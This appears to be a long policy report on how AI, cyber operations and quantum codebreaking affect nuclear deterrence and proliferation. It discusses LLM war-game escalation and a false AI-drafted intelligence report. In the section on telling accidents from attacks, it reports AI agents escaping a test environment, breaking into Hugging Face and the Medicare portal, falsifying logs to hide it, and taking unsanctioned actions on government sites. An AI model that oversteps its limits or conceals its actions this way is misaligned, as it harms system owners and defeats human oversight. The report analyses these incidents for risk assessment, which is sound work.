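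In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, published in August 2026, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues asked eight models for single recommendations instead of having them play each other. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and 25 each about arms control, stopping other states' nuclear programmes, and whether to build nuclear weapons. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by putting different real countries in the decision-maker's place and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Every model answered every prompt five times, with the options in random order, giving about 380,000 responses.

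In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear weapons. ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 per cent of its answers, the lowest share. GLM, another Chinese model, had the highest share at 23 per cent, nearly all of it threats. Gemini recommended both no escalation (58 per cent) and actual nuclear use (1.9 per cent) more often than any other model.

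Models that behaved alike on one subject often differed on another. Jensen and colleagues compared the eight models in pairs and found significant differences in 27 of 28 pairs on escalation, but in none on whether to build nuclear weapons. A defence ministry therefore can't assume that a model that is cautious on one kind of nuclear question will be equally cautious on the rest.

The same model often gave different answers when asked the same question again. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and at least four agreed on 67 per cent. Some of this variation comes from the researchers' settings, which allowed answers to differ between runs. But an officer who asks once gets one fluent recommendation, with no sign that asking again might produce a different one.

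### Rules, prompts and real staffs

Payne's scoring encourages escalation. The side that takes the more extreme action in a turn gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side that gains enough territory wins. A concession therefore loses territory almost by definition. The game treats nuclear war as mutual destruction only if both sides choose all-out war in the same turn, so a side that launches alone can win. In a real war between nuclear powers, the side attacked first would probably still have enough weapons to retaliate. A model that escalates under these rules may simply be playing the game well.

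The prompts pushed in the same direction. In one scenario, the aggressor read that the opportunity might not come again, and Claude cited this as a reason to press its advantage. The models also read that one of the two leaders was unpredictable and very tolerant of risk, which may partly explain why Gemini described its unpredictability as a tool.

Payne replies that all three models had the same briefings and played both sides, yet still behaved very differently. This is good evidence that the models differ. It does not rule out that the briefings raised the overall level of escalation, because a briefing that pushed all three models towards nuclear weapons would leave the differences between them intact.

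The scale may also exaggerate how often models used tactical weapons, because it ranks a threat of strategic attack (850) above the actual use of tactical weapons (450). If the count of tactical use includes every game in which a model went above 450, some of the 95 per cent may be games in which a model only made threats.

Some of Payne's comparisons rest on very few games. He contrasts the fast nuclear escalation between two copies of Claude with a 40-turn game in which two copies of GPT-5.2 never went beyond nuclear signalling. But each pair played only one game, and the two games used different scenarios. He accepts that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every finding.

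Jensen and colleagues' benchmark avoids the scoring problem because it has no winner and no correct answers, but it has other limits. A fixed list of options can leave out what a model would have recommended, such as a phone call to the other side. Telling the models that the state's survival was at stake and mentioning a nuclear strike as a possible response raised the share of nuclear answers for three of the eight models. Seven of the eight chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, and the benchmark provides no way to determine whether this is bias or sound strategy for a weak state with few other means.

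Other researchers have found similar sensitivity to wording. Jensen and colleagues cite one study in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

The two studies' results differ less than they seem to. Nuclear options made up between 8 and 23 per cent of the benchmark's answers, while every one of Payne's games included nuclear signalling, but each game gave a model many chances to choose a nuclear option. If a model picks a nuclear threat or nuclear use 8 per cent of the time, and its choices are independent, there is an 81 per cent chance that it will do so at least once in 20 turns. At 23 per cent, it is almost certain to. A low rate in single answers is therefore not very reassuring if staff consult the model throughout a long crisis.

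A model that advises a staff is one source of advice among several, and officers can ignore it. It does harm only if it recommends something dangerous and people go along with it. The games measure whether models make dangerous recommendations, but in an artificial setting. Whether people go along with them is roughly what experiments on automation bias measure, mostly with civilians and low stakes.

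A more direct test would put teams of officers through the same crisis, give some teams a model to consult, and compare how far each team escalated. It should also include a model that recommends restraint, since officers who defer to machines might defer to that one too.

### AI in the Iran war and in Ukraine

Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* reports that the United States used AI more in its 2026 war with Iran than in any earlier conflict. His sources said that tools including Claude sifted satellite images, intercepted signals and other data to flag possible targets for commanders. CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* cites two sources who also said the military was using Claude, but notes that the Pentagon had not said exactly how.

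Military Times cites a Washington Post report that software produced hundreds of strike coordinates on the first day of the war and helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds on average. If an analyst needs two hours to check a target carefully, 1,000 targets would take 2,000 hours, or 250 analysts each working an eight-hour shift. Planners may have checked many of the targets before the war began, but finding targets faster with software doesn't increase the number of analysts available to check them.

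After an American missile hit an Iranian elementary school and killed more than 150 people, many critics blamed AI. Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign instead held humans responsible, according to Albergotti (2026), *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Military Times reported preliminary findings that the coordinates came from old intelligence that nobody had updated to show the school.

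The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* quotes Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led early Pentagon work on AI. He said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, and that targeting had declined as a career over two decades. If he is right, the armed forces already had too few specialists to check targets before AI multiplied the number of possible ones.

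The strike is evidence about mistakes made at speed, and only indirectly about escalation, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with and the two sides were already at war. Evidence from Ukraine, where drone crews use semi-autonomous targeting systems at the front, is limited in a similar way. It shows that armies will adopt such tools quickly under pressure, but it is weak evidence of how leaders behave in a crisis before the shooting starts, because Russia had invaded long before these tools were common.

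There is even less evidence about AI in nuclear forces. CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* reports that an internal Pentagon memo hinted that Anthropic's AI was in use in areas including nuclear weapons and missile defence, but the memo did not make clear what the AI did there. Scharre and Depp, who think nuclear AI is a low priority for the Pentagon, mention work on using AI to protect nuclear command networks from cyberattack. Neither use necessarily involves warning or launch decisions.

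### The false report about a Chinese ship

One incident from the Iran war involved two nuclear powers. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military in the spring. The intelligence report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and the military began planning to intercept the ship.

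According to CNN's account, retold in The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about the ship's cargo and gave it both public information and secret intercepted signals. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo, and the analyst used AI again to turn the finding into an intelligence report. Officials looked into the report just before the operation and discovered the mistake.

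The second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first. The Azerbaijani news agency Report (2026) notes that the analyst put the claim into a standard format that military officials trust. A strange answer might have made a reader suspicious in a chat window, but in the usual format it looked like the work of an analyst who had weighed the evidence.

According to Report, CNN had four sources for the plan to intercept the ship, two for the claim that armed troops were preparing to board it, and two for the claim that aircraft were already in the air. The statement that the report "almost started a war" is one person's opinion. Report attributes that statement and the description of the report as "entirely false" to the same source, while The Indian Express attributes them to two different sources. CNN couldn't find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial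 or government product.

All of CNN's sources were anonymous, and neither the Pentagon nor the special operations command in the Pacific responded to its questions. Engadget also asked the Pentagon for comment and had received no answer when it published *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*. Much of the other coverage repeats CNN without adding sources, so it is not independent evidence of the incident. War on the Rocks (2026) then cited the near-miss as fact in an article on US–Chinese talks about AI.

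It is therefore fairly likely, though unconfirmed, that a false report written with AI led American forces to prepare to board a Chinese ship. The claim that war nearly followed is much weaker. Boarding a ship is less severe than sinking it, and nobody knows how China would have responded. American officials might have apologised after finding nothing, or an armed crew or Chinese escort might have fought the boarding party.

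CNN's sources described conditions that could lead to another such error. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* relays their view that younger analysts were more likely to trust AI tools without enough scrutiny, and that the technology put pressure on analysts to produce intelligence faster. Officials told CNN that the government had no single standard for verifying AI output. One source said similar errors had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence community.

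Even rare errors matter when so many people use AI. TechRadar's *It almost started a war* reports that more than 1.3 million people in the department used its chatbot platform, GenAI.mil, within five months, and entered tens of millions of prompts. If one prompt in a million led to a serious error that nobody caught, there would be tens of such errors in five months. Nearly all would probably involve something less dangerous than a Chinese ship.

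### Which mechanisms have evidence

| Mechanism | Best evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Less time to decide | The pace of targeting in the Iran war | No known case in which AI's speed made leaders widen a war |
| False or skewed warning | The 1983 alarm, without machine learning, and the 2026 ship report | No official confirmation of the ship report |
| Automation bias | Experiments with the public | Few tests on officers under real pressure |
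| Interaction between automated systems | War games between language models | No known case between two armed forces |

Automation bias has the strongest support, because researchers have produced it in controlled experiments. Its link to escalation depends on the warning being false or skewed, and the ship report, if CNN's sources are right, involved both automation bias and such a warning. The people who prepared the operation apparently had time to check the report, since they did so before anyone boarded the ship. They may have checked so late because they were in a hurry, but this is a guess.

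The argument about time is reasonable, but it rests mostly on predictions of what leaders would do in wars that have not happened. Some experts hope that earlier detection will give leaders more time to think. That will depend on whether governments use the extra minutes to check the evidence or to act earlier.

Interaction between automated systems is the least supported of the four. Payne's accident rule shows how it might work. One side's machine goes further than anyone intended, and the other side sees only the attack. But Payne wrote the rule into the game, so the accidents are not a finding. The nearest real cases, the cyber incidents that AI agents caused in 2026, did not involve two armed forces responding to each other. Rival militaries could learn more by running their own automated systems against each other in exercises and recording how often people had to intervene and whether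 they did so in time.

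## How AI-driven cyber operations and quantum codebreaking affect deterrence

A cyber operation means breaking into a rival's computers to steal information, or to disrupt or damage what those computers control. States have done this for decades, and AI is making it faster and cheaper. In 2026, AI agents also broke into outside systems without anyone ordering them to, so a government that finds an intruder now has to consider the possibility that no state sent it.

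### Why cyber operations fit deterrence badly

Deterrence by punishment works only if an attacker expects to be identified. Radar and satellites can show within minutes where a missile came from, but tracing a cyber intrusion can take weeks or months, and the answer usually gets more reliable the longer investigators work. In February 1998, while preparing to bomb Iraq, the United States discovered that somebody had hacked its military networks. Officials assumed it was Iraq, but the hackers were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, uses the case to show how a crisis can move faster than an investigation.

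Cyber weapons also lose their value once a state shows them. A government can parade its missiles without making them less dangerous, but if it reveals how it would get into a rival's network, the rival will repair the weakness. It can claim to have powerful cyber weapons without giving details, but then the rival has little reason to believe it. This is a problem for Hendrycks and Khoja's idea of using mild sabotage as a warning, because the rival may repair the weakness each warning exploits.

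*Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), a study of a possible crisis between the United States and China, finds that intrusions that lay the groundwork for a later attack closely resemble espionage. A victim that finds a hidden program needs time to work out what it can do. Acton points out that even if the victim is sure the program only collects information, the same weakness could let in a more destructive one. The discovery also proves that some of the victim's defences have failed, whereas a state that hides its missile launchers under netting rarely learns during a crisis whether the netting has worked.

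Deterrence by denial suffers less from these problems. If a state can keep operating after an intrusion, an attacker has less to gain, whether or not the state can tell who was responsible.

The historical record is more reassuring than the theory. *Deescalation Pathways and Disruptive Technology* cites decades of research showing that conflict in cyberspace does not usually lead to escalation, and that most operations have stayed below the level of armed conflict. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* acknowledges similar findings but concludes that nobody can dismiss the risk of escalation in a Sino-American crisis. The two positions are compatible, because a risk that is low on average can be serious in particular cases. Even if researchers examined 300 intrusions and none led to war, the true risk could be as high as about 1 per cent for each. Few of the known cases involved nuclear command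 networks during a war between nuclear powers.

### When conventional and nuclear forces share systems

Strategists call the mixing of nuclear and non-nuclear forces entanglement. The Carnegie Endowment's *Entanglement*, written by Russian and Chinese teams, applies the term to missiles that can carry either kind of warhead, forces that share bases, and non-nuclear weapons that threaten nuclear ones. Acton's *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018) concentrates on command and warning systems that serve both kinds of forces. For example, an American satellite that helps defend troops against conventional missiles may also warn of a nuclear attack, so an enemy that disables it to win a conventional battle would also damage nuclear warning.

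Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, calls these "incidental attacks" and gives several reasons to expect more of them. Cyber and anti-satellite weapons have improved, the United States relies more on shared systems than it used to, and it cut back on spare systems after the Cold War to save money. China, Russia and the United States all plan to attack command systems in a conventional war. NATO, for example, has few forces in the Baltic states and would need time to reinforce them. So Acton thinks the United States would probably try to gain time by striking targets deep inside Russia, including command systems.

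How the victim interprets the attack depends partly on how safe it thinks its nuclear forces are. China or Russia might fear that the United States was about to disarm it, and feel pressure to use its weapons before losing them. The United States does not expect to lose its whole arsenal, but it might conclude that Russia was blinding American missile defences before a nuclear attack. Acton calls this "misinterpreted warning". He also describes a "damage-limitation window", in which a state that plans to destroy enemy nuclear weapons in a war may act early because it fears that further damage to its command systems will soon make this impossible.

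Cyber operations add dangers that bombs do not. Malicious software aimed at a conventional network can spread to a nuclear one. It can also stay hidden, so a state may suspect an attack without any sign of one. For example, leaders might think there is a 10 per cent chance that a rival has secretly disabled part of their command network. If they run a search that would find such an intrusion only 30 per cent of the time, and it finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 7 per cent. The same result from a search that finds 99 per cent of intrusions would lower it to about 0.1 per cent.

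A worried state may then blame an ordinary breakdown on its enemy, especially if its own operators would otherwise take the blame. Acton also fears that in peacetime states might remove the electronic locks on nuclear weapons, in case a hacker uses the locks to block an authorised launch. Or they might give launch authority to the many junior officers who could fire without electronic communications.

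Experts disagree about how vulnerable nuclear command is. Acton thinks a cyberattack could at best be a "pause button" that delays retaliation. Three Russian experts he cites say their country's nuclear command is isolated and probably safe. Another Russian scholar calls cyber weapons probably the most dangerous of the new non-nuclear threats. According to two of their colleagues, Chinese analysts are acutely aware that hackers might get into China's system.

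The risk of escalation depends more on what leaders believe than on which experts are right. States can reduce the risk without an agreement. Nobody outside an American missile submarine knows where it is on patrol, so a hacker cannot steal its position from a network ashore. Acton suggests that states that track their mobile launchers consider stopping, so that there is no location data to steal. He also wants any American operation that would directly affect another country's nuclear command to require the president's approval.

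### What AI changes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures cyber skill by how long a task would take a human expert. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a fixed computing budget would succeed 80 per cent of the time at tasks that take experts 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months, or growing nearly threefold a year. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold a year. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

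These two models succeeded at nearly all of AISI's longest tasks, so the tests can no longer measure their abilities well. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and many of the task times are experts' estimates rather than timed attempts.

AISI also tests models on simulated company networks. Attacking one of these, called The Last Ones, requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. A later version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and completed one on a harder network in 3 of 10. But the models start with access to the network, and nobody is defending it. A nuclear command network would have defenders, and gaining access might be the hardest part.

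OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates Astra as the company's first model to reach "Critical", the level at which a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, found a meaningful risk to real systems but no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Astra did much better than OpenAI's previous model at finding and exploiting flaws (100 per cent against 85 per cent), but hardly better at evasion (52 per cent against 51 per cent). Intruders who must stay hidden in a military network for months need evasion most, so Astra's progress matters more for quick attacks than for secret preparation.

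AI also lets more people attempt a long cyber operation. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32, then stalled. If such attempts become cheap and common, investigators will have more suspects for each intrusion.

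### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws in their own systems, and AISI reports that some have made significant advances. Defenders also get a head start when companies restrict their best models to trusted users. AISI found that the leading downloadable models were about four to seven months behind closed models in performance, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. A joint British and American assessment found that Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, also trailed the leading American models.

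The head start helps only if defenders can repair their systems in time. If a warship or radar station takes a year to update, it could be exposed to attackers with downloadable models for five to eight months. A state with its own frontier models, or with stolen ones, would not have to wait.

Much also depends on whether both sides find the same flaws. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side's AI finds 90 per cent of them. If the searches are independent, the defender repairs 90 and the attacker finds 9 of the remaining 10, which is more than enough for an attack. If both sides use similar models that find the same 90, a defender who searches first leaves the attacker with nothing. The real overlap is probably somewhere between these cases, but nobody has measured it for military software.

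The evidence so far suggests that AI helps attackers more against ordinary networks that few people maintain than against well-defended ones, which are holding out for now. This is somewhat reassuring about nuclear command itself, but less so about the satellites, suppliers and conventional networks that nuclear forces also depend on, which may be easier to break into.

### Telling an accident from an attack

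In July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents using OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to the American broadcaster VOA, citing Reuters. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that they had first escaped from an isolated test environment. OpenAI admitted the breach the same month. No government controlled the agents, yet they showed the coordination and concealment that investigators often take as signs of a capable state.

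The breach in Australia came earlier but took longer to emerge. On 19 June an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, but Australia had not detected it. On 10 September OpenAI emailed an address for public tip-offs, where staff found the message almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email, about three months after the breach occurred.

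OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor". Prime Minister Anthony Albanese still expressed "extreme concern" to Sam Altman (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026) and raised the breach in a speech at the United Nations (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, 2026). His government set up a taskforce, which ITPro reports will consider whether anyone committed a crime. Albanese treated the breach as a dispute with a company rather than with the United States, which was easier because the two countries are allies.

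In September OpenAI disclosed that agents had also behaved unexpectedly on several American government websites over the summer. At the Department of Education, agents found developers' keys for accessing data but gathered only public information. Others took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere without being instructed to. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its latest models hours after the disclosure.

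Transluce, a laboratory that evaluates AI, also reported that agents that seemed to come from OpenAI tried and failed to hack an Education Department site. OpenAI has not confirmed this. The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США* adds that Transluce found further activity on sites of the Justice and Commerce Departments and five states. Although Transluce's specialists were looking for stray agents, they could not clearly link some of this activity to OpenAI.

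A government can also cause a cyber incident by accident. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how agents in one of its own cyber tests acted against real people and organisations in July. The technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), a programmer's weblog, reports 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts. As far as AISI knows, none of them did any harm. It is unclear whether the model, Mythos 5, recognised that its targets were real. If one of the targets had been a Russian defence company, Russian investigators could have correctly traced the activity to a British government body but wrongly concluded that Britain had ordered an attack.

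Such behaviour may become more common. In simulations that AISI reported in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models did.

A government that discovers an intruder could look for several kinds of evidence, but a careful attacker could fake some of them.

| Evidence | What it suggests | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's actions fit an ordinary task, such as looking up statistics | Accident | A state could give its agent a harmless task as cover |
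| The same agents visited many unrelated sites | Accident | An attacker could hide one target among many |
| A company admits responsibility and shares its records | Accident | A rival government may control the company, or the agents may have altered the records |
| The intruder stays in a military network for months | State spying or preparation | An agent may keep working because nobody has stopped it |

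Suppose a government expects states and stray AI agents to break into a sensitive network ten times each per year. Before investigating a new intrusion, it should put the chance that a state is responsible at 50 per cent. To be 90 per cent sure, it would need evidence nine times as likely to result from a state's operation as from a stray agent. A larger number of stray agents strengthens the case for waiting before responding, but it also makes it easier for a government to blame its own operation on one.

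An AI company's records are the best evidence of an accident, but they exist only if the model runs on the company's computers. When people run downloadable models privately, nobody else keeps a record. The US and Chinese governments would also be slow to believe an explanation from a company in the other country.

Melanie Sisson, in her remarks to VOA, divides the incidents that governments might report to each other into accidents and deliberate attacks. The reporting government has to know which kind occurred. The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 could carry an explanation quickly, but in the Medicare case OpenAI apparently had none to give for nearly two months. In a military crisis, leaders might have only hours. Faster reporting from companies to their own governments would therefore help more than a faster channel between the governments.

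### What a quantum computer would do to encryption

Quantum computers threaten secrecy in a different way. Much of today's encryption lets two parties who have never met agree on a secret key over an open line, and it depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in any useful time. RSA, one of the main methods, relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers whose product is a given number, typically 617 digits long. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could find these primes quickly. His method would also break elliptic-curve encryption, the main alternative.

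Ciphers in which both sides already share a secret key are much safer against quantum computers. The best known general quantum attack on AES-256, a standard cipher of this type, would need about 2¹²⁸ steps, which would take about ten billion billion years at a trillion steps a second.

Qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, are prone to errors, so a useful machine needs many of them to correct one another. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking a 2048-bit RSA key would take 20 million qubits and eight hours. In May 2025 Gidney lowered the estimate to fewer than a million qubits running for less than a week. He assumed the same quality of hardware both times, so the reduction came from better methods. Machines at the time had roughly a thousand qubits, and most were too unreliable for such a long calculation. Forecasts that consider only the growth in qubits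 could therefore predict codebreaking too late, because the number required may keep falling.

Governments have started to replace the vulnerable methods. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its first three standards for quantum-resistant encryption in August 2024. A draft timetable it released that November would discourage the use of the most common RSA keys after 2030 and end the use of all vulnerable methods after 2035. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wants organisations to finish planning by 2028, move their most important systems by 2031 and complete the change by 2035. The US National Security Agency also aims to complete the change in national security systems by 2035, with most new equipment complying from 2027.

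### Why traffic stored today matters

A spy agency can record encrypted messages now and read them when it has a quantum computer. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expresses the problem as an inequality. Let x be the number of years a secret has to last, y the years it will take to change the encryption, and z the years until a rival has a suitable quantum computer. There is a problem if

x + y > z

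Suppose changing the encryption (y) takes 10 years and the quantum computer arrives in 15. The noise a submarine makes may have to stay secret for 25 years (x), so x + y is 35. From year 15, a rival could read the last messages sent under the old encryption, which would stay useful for another 20 years. A submarine's position may matter for only a few days, so x is close to zero and changing the encryption within 10 years is soon enough.

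Stored traffic therefore mainly threatens intelligence and lasting secrets, such as weapon designs, the names of agents and weaknesses in defences. It could still affect deterrence indirectly. For example, an old report on how to recognise a submarine by its sound might help a rival find that submarine years later, without the quantum sensors that have attracted more attention.

Quantum codebreaking appears to pose a smaller direct threat to nuclear command, though the details are secret. According to public accounts, American launch crews check orders against sealed codes they already hold, so breaking RSA would not reveal them. Military networks can also distribute secret keys physically, which avoids the public-key exchange that a quantum computer could break.

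Digital signatures, which prove that a message or software update comes from its claimed sender, may be the weaker point. A quantum computer could forge many of today's signatures, helping an intruder plant false software. Encrypted messages can be collected now and decrypted later, but forgery would work only against equipment that still accepted the old signatures once such a computer existed. Satellites and submarines stay in service for decades and can be hard to update, so a state could meet its deadlines for office computers but miss them for these systems, where forgery would do the most harm.

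A state that built a codebreaking quantum computer would have good reason to hide it, as Britain hid its reading of German Enigma messages until the 1970s, because rivals would change their encryption as soon as they knew. This makes the computer, like most cyber weapons, poorly suited to making threats. The messages it decrypted might even calm a crisis by showing that a feared attack was not coming. But a rival that suspected its codes had been broken, without knowing what had been read, might disperse its launchers or cut back communications with its forces, and either step could look like preparation for war.

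## Whether AI spreads dangerous weapons to more states and groups

Most theories of deterrence start with two states that know a good deal about each other. If AI helps more states and groups get dangerous weapons, more crises will be possible, and some of the new actors will have little that others can threaten.

Nine nuclear states form 36 pairs, and 20 would form 190. The risk of war would not rise in proportion, since most pairs have no quarrel. But each new nuclear state adds one more suspect after an unclaimed attack. It also gives third parties more chances to set two rivals against each other, a possibility that Schelling's two-player model left out.

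A group without territory is hard to punish. Let G be what attackers gain if an attack succeeds, s their chance of success, L what they lose if the victim finds and punishes them, and a the chance that it does. Attackers who look only at averages will hold back when

aL > sG

With G = 10 and s = 0.5, a state that could lose 100 should hold back if it sees more than a 5 per cent chance of punishment. A small group with only 2 to lose would attack even if it were sure that the victim would find it. Defenders can still deter the group by making the attack likely to fail. If s falls to 0.1, a chance of punishment above 50 per cent is enough. (The numbers are only illustrative, and some terrorists don't mind dying, in which case defenders can only stop them.)

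The United States has deliberately left open whether it would answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons. A former White House homeland security adviser argues that this policy does not suit a world in which people outside secret state laboratories may be able to make deadly pathogens (*Foreign Affairs* essay, published in Bulgarian in Dnes.bg's *Изкуственият интелект променя биологичните оръжия*). The strategy in *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) combines prevention, early detection and a strong response with better attribution (working out who was responsible).

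### What makes a weapon spread

President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Alliances and the Non-Proliferation Treaty helped limit the spread. It also helped that a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which is scarce and usually takes large plants to make. Newer technologies have fewer such obstacles.

| | Cost | Skill | Materials | Visibility |
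|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Very high | A large trained workforce | Scarce and under guard | High, because of plants and tests |
| Armed drones | Low to moderate | Modest for small ones | Mostly commercial parts | Moderate, and obvious in use |
| AI software | Very high to develop, almost nothing to copy | Low to run, higher to use well | Advanced chips, mainly for training | Low |
| Biological agents | Moderate | Hands-on laboratory skill | Many have ordinary medical uses | Low, because the work resembles normal research |

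AI can supply knowledge but not materials such as uranium, so it should matter most where lack of knowledge is the main obstacle. That is often true of cyber operations, where the weapon is software. Biological weapons are harder to judge because much of the difficulty may lie in tacit skill, which people learn only through practice.

### Drones and AI targeting

Armed drones have already spread widely among states and non-state groups. Turkey has sold its Bayraktar TB2 to more than 30 countries. Iran supplied Russia with Shahed attack drones in 2022, and Russia then began to build its own. The Islamic State dropped small explosives from hobby drones in Iraq in 2016 and 2017, and the Houthis in Yemen have used Iranian-designed drones against Saudi Arabia and merchant ships.

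Few of these drones needed AI, since people steered them or gave them fixed coordinates. AI lets a drone continue an attack after jamming cuts its link to the operator. Jamming is one of the main defences against cheap drones, so buyers have good reason to want this.

Drones choosing their own targets are harder to document. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used Turkish-made drones capable of attacking without a data link, but it did not establish that the drones had selected anyone themselves. Burkhalter reports in *Will killer robots be banned after a conference in Geneva?* that the UN and the Red Cross still could not confirm in 2026 that anyone had used a fully autonomous weapon against people. Reports that Ukrainian drones use AI don't rule out human control. According to A News, the UN human rights office has warned that fully autonomous weapons could reach armed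 groups and criminals unless states prohibit them. A News also reports that governments agreed in November 2026 only to keep discussing rules for another two years.

AI targeting has spread less evenly than drones, because the software is of little use without satellites, intercepted signals and staff to supply it with data. The best-documented users are rich militaries, including Israel's in Gaza and America's in Iran. In May 2026 the Pentagon signed an agreement with seven AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks. Smaller states can buy satellite images commercially, so the barrier to using AI targeting may fall.

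Nimra Javed argues in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *How AI-enabled Targeting Could Intensify Global Arms Competition* that faster targeting makes states want more weapons. A list of targets is useless to a state without weapons to strike them. The White House said that American forces struck 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the Iran war, or about 340 a day. At that rate, 1,000 missiles would last about three days if each target took one missile. The war depleted US stocks of Tomahawk missiles, and the US Navy has asked for a 1,200 per cent increase in production.

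Javed accepts there is no evidence that AI caused the extra demand. Any large air campaign uses up missiles, and the Navy would have had to replace them no matter how its planners chose the targets. Her argument would be stronger if armed forces with AI targeting were found to use more munitions per day than similar forces without it. Her argument is still plausible, and if she is right, AI would add to arms races even in weapons that contain no AI.

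### How far open models trail closed ones

A government can count the drones that leave its ports, but it has no such control over open-weight models, because their developers publish the numerical parameters for anyone to download, run and modify.

*Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI, put these models an average of about three months behind the best closed ones in October 2025. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the lag since January had averaged four months, or 8 points on its index of general capability, which is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

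In July 2026, AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the leading models in cyber skills. In October, Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, a newer Chinese model. The two groups used different tests, so the gap has not necessarily widened. AISI warned that its result could not predict whether open models would improve as suddenly as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did.

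A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability when closed models are improving quickly. GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model when it came out, but CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged it significantly less capable at cyber operations than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but also trailed the American leaders.

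According to AISI, once a developer publishes a model, it can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and users can remove its safeguards. Published models also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. A critic in the same article replies that hospitals can't change their tactics in a week, as ransomware gangs can. Attackers can also exploit published security fixes. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the update.

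Hendrycks and colleagues propose three ways to keep dangerous AI from terrorists: tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights from theft, and making companies build in safeguards against misuse. Open-weight models weaken all three. Anyone can download the weights without stealing them, and users can modify the models to remove their safeguards. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier models within a year or less, so tracking advanced chips would not stop a group that is willing to wait from running one.

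Export controls on chips are better at slowing states than terrorists. A state needs huge numbers of chips to train a leading model or run thousands of agents at once, but a small group needs only enough to run a few copies of somebody else's model.

Better security against model theft also matters mainly for competition between states. On present figures, stealing a leading closed model would give the thief a head start of several months over people who waited for a comparable open one. That could be decisive for an intelligence agency preparing an operation, but a terrorist group can often wait. Security gives defenders time to prepare, as long as companies do not publish equally dangerous models first. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary review of frontier models for cyber risk leaves out open models.

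### Whether AI helps novices in biology

AISI says its cyber tests can't show how far open models lag behind the frontier in other fields, so the gap in biology may be smaller or larger. The larger uncertainty is how much even the best models help states or groups acquire dangerous weapons.

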